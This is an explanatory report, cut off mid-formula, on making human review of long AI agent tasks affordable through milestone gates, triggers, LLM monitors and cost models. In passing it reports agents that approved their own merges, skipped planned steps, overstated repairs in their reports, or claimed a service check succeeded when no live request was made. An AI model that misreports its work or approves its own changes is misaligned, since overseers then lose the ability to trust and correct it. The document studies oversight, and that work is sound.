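# Milestone and checkpoint reviews for keeping oversight of long AI agent tasks affordable

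## Milestone reviews and the cost of overseeing long agent tasks

In a milestone review, a person examines an intermediate deliverable at a set point in a longer task. Product developers, software teams and defense agencies have long used such reviews to catch mistakes before more work builds on them. People can now also use them to oversee AI agents, which are built on language models and can work for hours or days on one assignment. Reading everything an agent did takes time in proportion to how much it did. A few reviews at well-chosen points might take much less time, provided that serious faults do not go unnoticed between them.

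An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as running a command or editing a file, receiving the result, and choosing again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes the agent, which decides what to do next, from the harness, the surrounding software that carries out its commands, stores its notes and retries after failures.

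A long task here is one that would take a skilled person many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adds that the parts of the work must depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This condition matters for milestone reviews because they divide a task into pieces that are not fully independent.

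### A week-long task

Suppose a bicycle-rental company asks an agent to build a data-analysis tool. The tool must read trip records from the company's docking stations, clean them, estimate demand at each station, and draw charts that help staff decide where to move bicycles overnight. A skilled person would need a 40-hour work week to build it. The company is fictional, and all the numbers in this example are illustrative assumptions.

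The work falls into five parts of about a day each. The agent first writes a specification, a description of what the tool must do. It then builds the loader, which reads and cleans the records, followed by the demand estimator, the charts and the assembled tool. Each is a deliverable, something the agent hands over that a person can examine. A review of the specification is a gate if the reviewer can stop, redirect or cancel the work there; otherwise it is a progress report. The review interval, the amount of agent work between two reviews, is equivalent to a day of skilled human work. In agent software, a gate is usually a checkpoint, where the agent pauses for a person to confirm its work.

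### Three review schedules

The company could have someone approve every action. If the agent takes 2,000 actions and each approval takes a minute, the reviewer spends about 33 hours on a job that would have taken 40 by hand. In return, a person can stop a harmful command, such as one that deletes the trip records, before it runs. But approving actions one by one is a poor way to catch errors that come from a combination of actions. Action 412 may be a sensible way to fill a blank cell and action 1,630 a sensible way to average a column, but a reviewer who saw them hours apart is unlikely to notice that they conflict. Reviewers also look less closely at what they approve after facing one prompt after another, a problem that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

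End-only review, in which the reviewer checks only the finished result, might take four hours, but it catches mistakes late. For example, an agent might misread the request on the first day and build a tool that counts the trips people took, when the company wanted the trips people would have taken if a bicycle had been available. The agent would then spend four more days building on the mistake. The agent does the rework, but the reviewer must check a second finished tool, which brings the total review time to eight hours. End-only review may also miss some errors entirely. Mitchell and colleagues hold that AI systems err at rates and in patterns that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably detect.

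Reviewing each of the five deliverables at its own gate takes the reviewer five hours, at an hour per gate. If nothing goes wrong, that is an hour more than a single review at the end. If the agent misreads the request, the reviewer catches the mistake at the first gate, sends the specification back, and spends six hours instead of eight. On these numbers, the gates save time only if the agent makes that kind of early mistake more than one time in three. The case for gates therefore depends on how often agents go wrong and how early.

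Milestone reviews can also miss integration errors, which are faults that appear only when separately accepted parts are combined. Suppose some docking stations lose their network connection for a day. The loader fills the gaps with zeros, and the reviewer accepts the cleaned table after checking that it has no blanks. The demand estimator treats a zero as a day on which nobody wanted a bicycle. The reviewer tries it on a sample week without outages, gets sensible numbers, and accepts it too. Once the agent joins the two parts, the charts steer bicycles away from every station with a bad connection. The fifth gate, on the assembled tool, could catch this error, and a reviewer who checks only at the end could also miss it. But the milestone reviewer has already approved both parts by then and may look less hard for that reason.

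### How long the tasks have become

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR times paid professionals on a set of software tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Human time measures a task's difficulty, and the agent's own running time can be much shorter.

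METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source. It reports that the first estimate was 14.5 hours and that METR corrected its method in March. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert puts at 16 hours or more. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

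Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November, using tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The bicycle tool would then be right at the limit of what agents can do. A drawback of the longer suite is that most of its human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

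A time horizon such as "a work week" is a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

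Agents do worse on the work companies give them than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' unaided success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam takes such data as proof that benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do. According to Faisal, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. His 80% criterion is stricter than METR's usual 50%, so these figures do not compare directly with the work week. The direction of the gap is still hard to dispute, and METR itself reports that agents do worse on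 messier tasks and worse again when scored holistically rather than automatically.

Together, the two sets of figures show that agents can now attempt week-long tasks but fail at many of them. Even if the true 50% horizon were 40 hours, agents would fail about half of such tasks. The failures are also hard for a reviewer to predict. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

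### Why longer tasks strain the reviewer

Part of the difficulty is the volume of work. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week of human-equivalent work can reach the reviewer within a day or two. People also run several agents at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, and that two thirds of them had four or more agents running at peak times. Someone who received four finished tools like the bicycle company's in one day would need 16 hours to review them if all the review happened at the end.

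A single pass/fail check at the end also gives the reviewer less information as the task gets longer. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in all six research areas they surveyed, from planning to safety, and found that researchers respond by producing signals about individual steps. A final test can easily miss the failures they describe, such as an agent losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting from its original goal. Their survey gives a reason to check a task before it ends, though one person sorted the literature, largely by keyword rules, and the survey does not test human reviewers.

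Automatic tests could replace some human review, but they are least useful for the work that most needs a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The bicycle company's specification is similar work, since no test can establish that the agent chose the right meaning of "demand".

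The remaining difficulty is that a person judging a decision halfway through a long run must keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done and its current state. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that people cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of single parts). Milestone reviews invite both shortcuts, the first when the reviewer approves a specification and the second when the reviewer approves a tested component. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not test staged review, so it leaves open whether regular reviews would keep a reviewer familiar with the work or simply create more occasions for the same shortcuts.

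### How review time grows with task length

Review time grows linearly with task length if a task four times as long needs four times the review, sublinearly if it needs less, and superlinearly if it needs more. The table's figures are all assumptions, and each case starts at one hour of review for a 10-hour task.

| Growth of review cost | 10-hour task | 40-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
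| Sublinear (doubles when the task quadruples) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Linear (quadruples when the task quadruples) | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Superlinear (grows eightfold when the task quadruples) | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |

For a 40-hour task, a company could manage any of the three. For a 160-hour task, about a month of skilled work, review time ranges from half a day to more than a week and a half. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would go from 40-hour to 160-hour tasks in a little over seven months.

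Gates alone do not make review time grow more slowly than task length. If the bicycle company keeps its one-hour gate after every day's worth of work, a 160-hour project has 20 gates and takes 20 hours to review, four times the five hours for the week-long project. Review time grows more slowly than task length only if longer tasks have more widely spaced gates or shorter individual reviews, and wider spacing lets more work build on an undetected mistake. Reviewers may also have to check the joins between parts. Five parts can form 10 pairs, and 20 parts can form 190. Most pairs will never interact, but if a reviewer had to check even a fixed share of them, review time would rise much faster than task length.

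Whether milestone reviews can keep oversight affordable depends on two things. The first is whether the time a person spends per task, including rework, grows more slowly than the length of the task. The second is whether errors survive between stages that a reviewer has accepted one by one. Measuring only one of these is not very useful, because reviewers can always save time by checking less.

The evidence on these questions varies in how directly it applies to long agent tasks. Cost models and formal arguments show what follows from their assumptions, which real agents and reviewers may not meet. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of staging, but usually on tasks that take minutes or hours. Field studies of code review cover real work, though teams that review in small steps may differ in other ways from teams that do not. Logs and interviews from people who supervise agents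 are the most direct evidence, but they cover only a short history. Benchmarks of repeated changes to the same code can expose damage that a single acceptance test misses. Surveys of product development, defense acquisition records and histories of particular weapon programs cover projects that ran for years under formal gates. People did the work in those projects, and rework was slow and expensive, whereas an agent may redo a week's work overnight. Their lessons about undetected errors therefore probably apply to agents better than their cost calculations do. Research funding is a difficult case because nobody can say in advance what the milestones should be.

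## How checkpointed agent work is meant to run

Recent proposals from software companies and researchers describe much the same sequence for agent work under milestone reviews, though no standard yet sets one. A person approves a specification and a plan. The agent works within declared limits and pauses at set points, or sooner if something triggers a pause. It then hands over the work with evidence of how it did it, and the person accepts it, sends it back with corrections, or stops the task.

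The specification sets limits as well as the goal. The one that Schmalbach (2026) tested on coding agents in *Software Delegation Contracts* lists the objective, what is out of scope, the files and commands the agent may use, the actions it must not take, the evidence it must return and the conditions for acceptance. For example, the bicycle company might let its agent read the trip records but not change them. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) describe such a document as a contract between people and agents, which lets a reviewer check the result against an agreed text instead of guessing the intent from the code. They present their model as a first step, not validated theory, because it rests mostly on practitioners' reports.

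Because an agent may ignore written limits, *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) assigns enforcement to the surrounding software, which checks the agent's tool calls and data access against the declared permissions.

The person's decision also needs a record. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, proposes storing each decision in the project's version history, linked to the deliverable it concerns, so that whoever works on the next part can find it. Such records can be incomplete. At one fintech startup, according to *Who Approved This?* (2026), the records showed which account had approved a change but not who had decided, and agents had submitted the approvals for 71 merges.

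### When the agent pauses

Fixed gates are useful for catching mistakes that the agent does not notice. An agent that has misread the word "demand" has no reason to ask about it, so only a scheduled review of the specification will reveal the error. Fixed gates also let the reviewer plan the day, but they do not prevent harmful actions between gates.

Triggers cover that gap, and the simplest ones depend on facts that software can check. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay Sarah a $500 bonus. Two employees match the name and the request gives no reason for the bonus, so a checkpoint blocks the payment and returns a list of the missing fields to the agent. Once the agent knows which Sarah to pay, another check searches the conversation for an explicit approval and blocks the payment again if there is none. This kind of trigger suits irreversible actions,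 because asking afterwards is too late.

Uncertainty is harder to detect because many ambiguities do not show up as an empty field. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the person and the AI decide before the work starts which milestones and ambiguities deserve a check-in. For a literature review, a milestone might be the outline, and an ambiguity might be whether to include unpublished papers. The AI could then draft the review both ways so the person can choose between concrete versions. The weakness is that the agent must recognize the ambiguity when it arises.

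A budget trigger does not depend on such insight. The roadmap would let a person cap the time, energy or tokens (the word fragments that models process) an agent may use before it must report back. A cap will stop an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that makes a wrong assumption while using little of its budget.

Triggers also interrupt users. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of the OpenClaw agent had little trouble with checks before or after a run, but objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved.

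### How much review each step gets

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts an agent's actions by risk and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies a person of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. Automatic filters remove clear policy violations first, so that people see mainly the ambiguous cases. If the reviewer does not answer in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, argues for keeping reviews of small, reversible changes light because teams learn to bypass checks that apply equally everywhere.

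A report from an international scientific meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, takes a similar position. The report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and that oversight should consist of structured human decisions at defined intervention points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Other tools besides approval checkpoints include live monitoring, review of work in batches and help from other AI systems. The Singapore government's framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits that the user has set. These documents record what experts and companies agree on, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of what works.

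Sorting actions by risk does little to prevent integration errors. Filling the gaps in the trip records with zeros is low-risk and reversible by any of these standards, so the bicycle company's agent would do it without asking.

A reviewer can save time on finished work by inspecting a random sample. Suppose the bicycle company has 200 stations, ten of which lost their connection. A random sample of 20 stations would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one station had an outage, the chance would be one in ten. Sampling therefore works well for recurring faults but poorly for a single bad decision that affects the whole tool.

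The Singapore report also endorses relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable, so that people can focus on work where errors are likely. But a good record has to be long to be strong evidence of reliability. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one deliverable out of ten still has a 12% chance of producing 20 sound ones in a row. Deliverables with faults that reviewers missed also count as successes, and a good record on data loaders is weak evidence that the agent will do well on demand estimates.

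### Moving the main review to the plan

GitLab argues that the most valuable checkpoint usually comes before the agent builds anything. Once an agent has written the code, it has settled the approach, the scope and the assumptions. A reviewer can still find coding errors but will rarely reverse a bad plan. GitLab would therefore have a person review the approach, the success criteria and the edge cases first, then do a lighter code review to check that the agent carried out the trusted plan. Where agents run a whole workflow within set guardrails, the person may not look again until the agents have finished, and then mainly reviews the problems the agents could not resolve.

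In the bicycle example, this gate catches the misread request before anything is built on it. The approved plan also gives the later check something definite to compare the result with. GitLab supports the argument with reasons and examples from practice, but reports no measurements of errors caught or time saved.

The objection is that a reviewer can approve a sensible plan for the loader and the agent can still fill the gaps with zeros, either because the plan does not mention outages or because the agent departs from it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plan to Action* that departures are common. They analyzed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real software bugs, under a standard plan and several variations of it. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, for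 example, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out steps or took them in the wrong order. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average.

Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps reduced the violations and raised the success rate, so part of the problem is easy to fix. The study also partly supports GitLab, because a poor plan did more harm than no plan. But it is limited evidence about human gates, because the plans were generic four-step instructions that no person had reviewed, and the models were weaker than today's best. Newer models may follow a plan more closely, but a lighter second review is safe only if someone has checked that they do.

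### What the reviewer receives

At a gate, the reviewer should be able to see what the agent did without reconstructing it from logs. The roadmap describes an evidence packet with a short summary on top and test logs and execution records underneath, which the reviewer opens only where needed. The packet should show that the work is complete, properly tested by the agent, and tidy enough to maintain. It should also show why the agent made its main choices and how someone could retrace them. AWS asks for similar contents, including the agent's reasoning and the likely impact, when an agent requests approval for a single action.

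Agents rarely supply such evidence unprompted. Schmalbach ran coding agents 64 times on ten small tasks, giving them either an ordinary request, an explicit contract, or (in four runs) a contract with a fixed reporting template. Every run passed the hidden tests, so the contract made no difference to correctness, but it did change the reports. None of the agents given an ordinary request listed known limitations, while 80% of those given a contract did. Only the agents given the template listed remaining risks and included a checklist for the reviewer, and they did so in all four runs.

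The contract raised token use by 13% and running time by 38%, which is worthwhile if it saves a person's time. Whether it does is unknown, because the reviewers were language models and Schmalbach did not measure review time. The average report also grew from 769 characters to 1,661 with the contract and 2,716 with the template, so a person would have more to read. Packets can also be inaccurate. One agent reported repairing four failing tests when only two had failed, and one of the three reviewers did not flag the error.

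### Five gates for the bicycle tool

With these pieces in place, the bicycle company could run its week-long task as follows. The details are illustrative.

| Gate | Deliverable | Evidence from the agent | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specification and plan | Its reading of the request, with open choices listed | Does "demand" mean the trips people wanted to take, including those they could not? |
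| 2 | Loader and cleaned trip table | Every rule for changing or filling values, with counts | Can the next part tell "no trips" from "no data"? |
| 3 | Demand estimator | Results for a normal station, an empty one and one with an outage | Are the estimates sensible in all three cases? |
| 4 | Charts | Sample charts beside the figures behind them | Would night staff reading them move bicycles to the right places? |
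| 5 | Assembled tool | A full run from raw records for a week with outages | Do the recommendations hold up, including at the stations that lost their connection? |

The question at the second gate is the one that could expose the outage error early. To ask it, the reviewer must know how the estimator will use the table, so asking a good question at one gate requires knowing the plan for the next. The company would add triggers between the gates, such as a pause before the agent changes any original record or spends more than its daily budget.

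### Finding the choices an agent did not mention

Those questions are easy to write for an example whose fault is known in advance, but in real work the reviewer has to find the few choices that matter among thousands. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a monitor. It reads an agent's work and points the user to decisions worth checking.

Their method organizes the evidence before the monitor sees it. Ordinary software, with no language model, splits the record into small units and notes where each came from. It then groups the units that belong to one activity, for instance what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It also links related groups, and for code it shows them beside the matching passages of the task document. The monitor reads the organized evidence and judges which decisions the user should verify.

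The researchers tested eight models as monitors on 300 software examples. In a third of these, they had deleted requirements from the task document, and the monitor had to spot what the document no longer specified. In another third, they had altered the code so that it broke a documented rule but still passed the existing tests. The remaining examples were real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only the record up to that objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it.

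The evidence views helped most with finding altered code. All eight models located it better with the views than from the raw files, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. The gains were smaller on the real sessions, which most resemble a milestone review. Seven of the eight models improved at naming the decision, but the best score rose only from 0.513 to 0.518. Working from the raw record, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions, but only 42% of the longest. The views raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 points.

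False alarms from a monitor also take up the reviewer's time. In a separate test on real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with evidence views flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a user's attention, but also 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the sessions that did not need attention, but caught just 54% of those that did. Better presentation alone will not fix these errors, because the relevant events were already in view whenever one of the three models the researchers audited failed on the real sessions.

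Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software prompts a review before the agent carries out a plan. It prompts another before the agent reports back if a tool has failed, the approach has changed, or the agent has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. The researchers ran five research tasks, adapted from publicly documented problems, once with these reviews and once without.

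| Task | Without the reviews | With the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a setting for a classifier | Assumed that accuracy mattered more than recall, and said so only afterwards | Asked first, and the user chose accuracy |
| Compare a search method with random search | Missed that backup code had changed the randomization | Restored the original randomization and reran the test |
| Improve a classifier with extra training data | Reported a gain of 3.3 points | Found that 8 of the 80 extra samples came from the data used for scoring, and kept the original version |
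| Verify a connection to an outside service | Reported success | Reported that a stored response had passed the check, with no live request |
| Compare two training methods | Recommended the one it had tuned with 167 runs, against one run for the other | Reported that unequal tuning prevented a fair comparison |

A final score would not reveal these kinds of fault, but the reviews brought each one to the user's attention. They mostly changed what the user knew, and only the third task ended with the agent rejecting a version that it delivered when there were no reviews. The evidence is still thin. Each task ran once per condition, and the researchers chose tasks with a known problem, so the comparison cannot show how often reviews would interrupt sound work. Codex also reviewed its own choices, and the researchers did not measure how long a person would take to act on the findings.

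## Cost models: how often to review and how the total grows

The bicycle company's gates come at the end of each day, and the reviews that Sun and colleagues added to Codex can start after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. Neither interval comes from a calculation, but a simple one can estimate the interval that minimizes the total time spent reviewing and searching for errors.

### A formula from computing

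Computer engineers solved a similar problem when they worked out how often a program should save its state. A program that crashes loses everything it has done since its last save, so saving rarely means repeating more work after a crash, while saving often wastes machine time. Programmers call these saves checkpoints too, but no person confirms anything at them. In 1974, Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the best time between saves is about √(2 × the time one save takes × the average time between failures). At one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and failures came just under 15 hours apart, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the formula ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

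*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) splits the running time into useful computing, saving checkpoints, repeating lost work and restarting. On average, a failure strikes about halfway through the interval between checkpoints, so about half an interval of work must be repeated. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013), wasted time is lowest when the time spent saving equals the time lost to failures.

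Young assumed that someone notices a failure at once, but an agent's mistake can stay hidden until a person looks. Reviewing an agent also differs because the agent can redo its own work, so the scarce resource is the time a reviewer spends finding the mistake.

### The formula for reviews

Suppose each review takes the reviewer *a* hours of overhead, such as recalling the task and opening the files, however much work it covers. The agent makes *λ* errors per hour of work, measured by how long the work would take a skilled human. The reviewer notices an error at the next review and searches the work for its source, which takes *r* reviewer-hours per hour of agent work searched. Reviews come *s* hours apart.

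For each hour of agent work, the reviews themselves cost *a/s*. A search covers half an interval on average and costs *rs*/2, so errors add *λrs*/2:

cost per hour of agent work = *a/s* + *λrs*/2

The two terms are equal when *s* = √(2*a*/(*λr*)). This interval gives the minimum cost, √(2*aλr*) per hour of agent work.

Suppose a review takes half an hour (*a* = 0.5), searching an hour of agent work takes 15 minutes (*r* = 0.25), and the agent averages one error every 50 hours (*λ* = 0.02). The best interval is about 14 hours, and a 40-hour task takes 2.8 reviewer-hours. An agent with this error rate would have a 45% chance of finishing the 40 hours without a mistake, so the assumed error rate roughly fits the week-long horizons in METR's November update.

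| Reviews in a 40-hour task | Interval | Hours on reviews | Hours searching for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 hours | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 hours | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4 hours | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The exact review interval matters little near the best value. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so a company could misjudge the error rate by a factor of four and add no more than 25% to the total. Five daily gates add about half an hour to the total compared with the best schedule.

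Some extra work adds to the total without changing the best review schedule. If the reviewer needs 20 minutes to explain each correction, that time is the same whenever the review takes place. Aupy and colleagues found the same for computer errors that take a while to show up. As long as older saves remain available, the delay adds a fixed amount of time per error and doesn't change the best interval between saves.

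If the reviewer has to go over the whole interval after an error, instead of half of it on average, the 2 drops out of the formula for the best interval. For the 40-hour task, that interval falls to 10 hours and the total rises to 4 reviewer-hours. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) gives the equivalent result for data errors that only a check can reveal.

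The error rate can also vary during a task, since an agent is more likely to misread the request on the first day than on the fourth. In this model, reviews should be twice as frequent where the error rate is four times as high, which supports GitLab's advice to concentrate on the plan. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* covers the general case, where the frequency of checks varies over time and the loss grows with the time a failure goes unnoticed. It also gives a schedule that limits the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown.

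### What happens when tasks get longer

A 160-hour task with the same error rate as the 40-hour task also has a best review interval of 14 hours, and it takes 11.3 reviewer-hours, four times as many. Choosing the interval well reduces the reviewer time needed per hour of work, but that rate doesn't change with task length, so the total grows linearly.

The total grows more slowly only if agents make fewer errors per hour on the longer tasks. If the error rate *λ* falls fourfold to 0.005, the best interval doubles to 28 hours and the 160-hour task takes 5.7 reviewer-hours, twice as many as the 40-hour task. Review time is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the rate would have to fall sixteenfold for the longer task to need no more review than the shorter one. If the rate doubled to 0.04 instead, the longer task would take 16 reviewer-hours, nearly six times as many as the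 shorter one.

The same agent has no reason to be more careful on a longer task, and the drift and forgotten decisions that Chen and colleagues describe suggest that it may become less careful. Newer agents could have lower error rates. If errors arrive at random and a single one makes a task fail, an agent's 50% time horizon is about 0.69/*λ*, so each doubling of the horizon halves the error rate. If a company lengthened its tasks only as fast as horizons grew, its review time would grow with the square root of task length. With today's agent, a task four times as long would take four times as much review time.

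Error rates on real work may also be much higher. If OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks typically take six hours and each failure counts as one error, the agents' 35% success rate implies about 0.175 errors per hour, nearly nine times the assumed value. The formula would then space reviews less than five hours apart and give a total of 8.4 reviewer-hours for a 40-hour task.

### When errors are frequent

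The formula is accurate only when *λs*, the expected number of errors between two reviews, is well below one, and the last calculation falls outside that range. When *λs* is larger, two errors may fall in the same interval, the first error tends to come before the midpoint, and the agent's second attempt may contain new mistakes.

Daly tested the equivalent condition by simulating a 500-hour computation in which each save took five minutes. When failures came 24 hours apart, the best interval between saves was about 8% of the time between failures, and the simple formula worked well. At six hours apart, it was 16%, and the formula began to lose accuracy, though its interval was still reasonable. At 15 minutes apart, it was about 61%, and the formula failed entirely. The assumed 40-hour example, at 28%, is in the doubtful range, so its 2.8-hour interval is only approximate. The example based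 on OpenAI's tasks is at 84%, higher than in the case where the formula failed.

Errors may also come in clusters. Young noticed that computer failures clustered because people thought they had fixed the cause when they had not. Agents' errors cluster by task, as in METR's GPT-5 results. Using an average error rate would then lead a company to review easy tasks too often and hard ones too rarely.

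### Reviewers who miss errors

The models so far assume that every review catches every error. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues studied automatic checks that catch only a share *q* of data errors. They score each check as *q*/(2 − *q*) divided by its cost. Before dividing by cost, a check that catches half the errors scores one third and a complete check scores one, so the partial check is better only if it costs less than a third as much.

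When a review misses an error, the reviewer who later catches it has to search back through more work. If every review has the same chance *q* of catching an error, the average search grows from *s*/2 to *s*/2 divided by the same fraction as before, *q*/(2 − *q*). If each review catches half the errors, searches are three times as long, the best interval shrinks from 14 hours to about 8, and the 40-hour task takes 4.9 reviewer-hours instead of 2.8. A 160-hour task at the lower error rate still takes only twice as much review time as the 40-hour task, 9.8 hours. Review time would grow faster if reviewers became less attentive on longer tasks.

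But later reviews can catch an earlier error only if the reviewer rechecks work already reviewed. In the assumed example, the agent makes an average of 0.8 errors in 40 hours. Suppose the company holds five daily reviews, and each catches half the errors remaining in the work it covers. If every review covers all the work so far, about 0.16 errors remain at the end. If each covers only the latest day's work, 0.4 remain, the same number as after a single review at the end that catches half.

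Reviewing only new work would also appear to take less time, since nobody searches for an error that hasn't been noticed. The formula leaves out the harm a missed error does to the people who rely on the finished tool.

False alarms also waste effort. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues proved that checks that raise them are of limited use, because each alarm makes the program go back and repeat correct work. When a false alarm goes to a reviewer, they search for an error that isn't there. This is a drawback of monitors that raise many false alarms, as one did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

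### The cost of reading

The formula also treats a review of 28 hours of work as taking no longer than a review of 14, but in practice a reviewer has to read what the agent produced. If reading takes 0.05 reviewer-hours, or three minutes, for each hour of agent work, a daily gate takes 54 minutes, close to the hour assumed for the bicycle company.

| Reviewer-hours (all values assumed) | 40-hour task, *λ* = 0.02 | 160-hour task, *λ* = 0.02 | 160-hour task, *λ* = 0.005 |
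|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and searches | 2.8 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Reading everything once | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 4.8 | 19.3 | 13.7 |

Reading time grows in proportion to the length of the task, whatever the review interval or error rate, so the total can't fall below it. Even with the fourfold fall in the error rate, the total nearly triples, from 4.8 to 13.7 hours. For a 640-hour task with another fourfold fall, reviews and searches would take 11.3 hours and reading would take 32. As tasks get longer, the total gets closer to growing linearly, however good the agents are.

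Rereading accepted work at every review takes much more time. If each daily review covers everything so far, five reviews on a 40-hour task take 6 hours of reading, and twenty reviews on a 160-hour task take 84 hours.

A reviewer can get below the floor by reading only a sample. Reading a quarter of the 160-hour task would take 2 hours instead of 8. But if a review then catches only a quarter of the errors, and missed errors have the same chance of being caught at each later review, the time spent on reviews and searches rises from 5.7 hours to about 15. The total is then about 17 hours, compared with 13.7 for reading everything. Sampling is still a better choice for recurring faults.

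Alternatively, the agent could hand over a deliverable of fixed size at every gate, such as a two-page summary with a set number of test results. Reading it adds to *a*, the fixed time per review. If it takes 0.4 hours, the 40-hour task takes 3.8 reviewer-hours and the 160-hour task at the lower error rate takes 7.6, so review time again only doubles. The reviewer gets less detail, though, because the same two pages have to cover 38 hours of work instead of 19, and someone has to choose what to leave out. If the agent chooses, it can easily omit the rule that turns missing trip records into zeros, because it saw nothing wrong with that rule. Schmalbach's tests suggest that the company would need to specify what the summary must contain.

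### A schedule for work that comes in steps

The formula treats the agent's work as uniform, but some steps are riskier than others. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that schedules reviews step by step. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the record from the beginning to find the step that had failed. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that step on.

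In the model, the work is either correct or incorrect after each step, and each step has its own probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, the work stays incorrect until someone fixes the error. Before each step, the software either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check the work, which is the only way to find out whether it is correct.

Let T[*i*, *j*] be the expected time still needed if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Let B[*j*] be the lowest expected time from step *j* onward, after comparing every possible next check. Then T[*i*, *j*] is the sum of:

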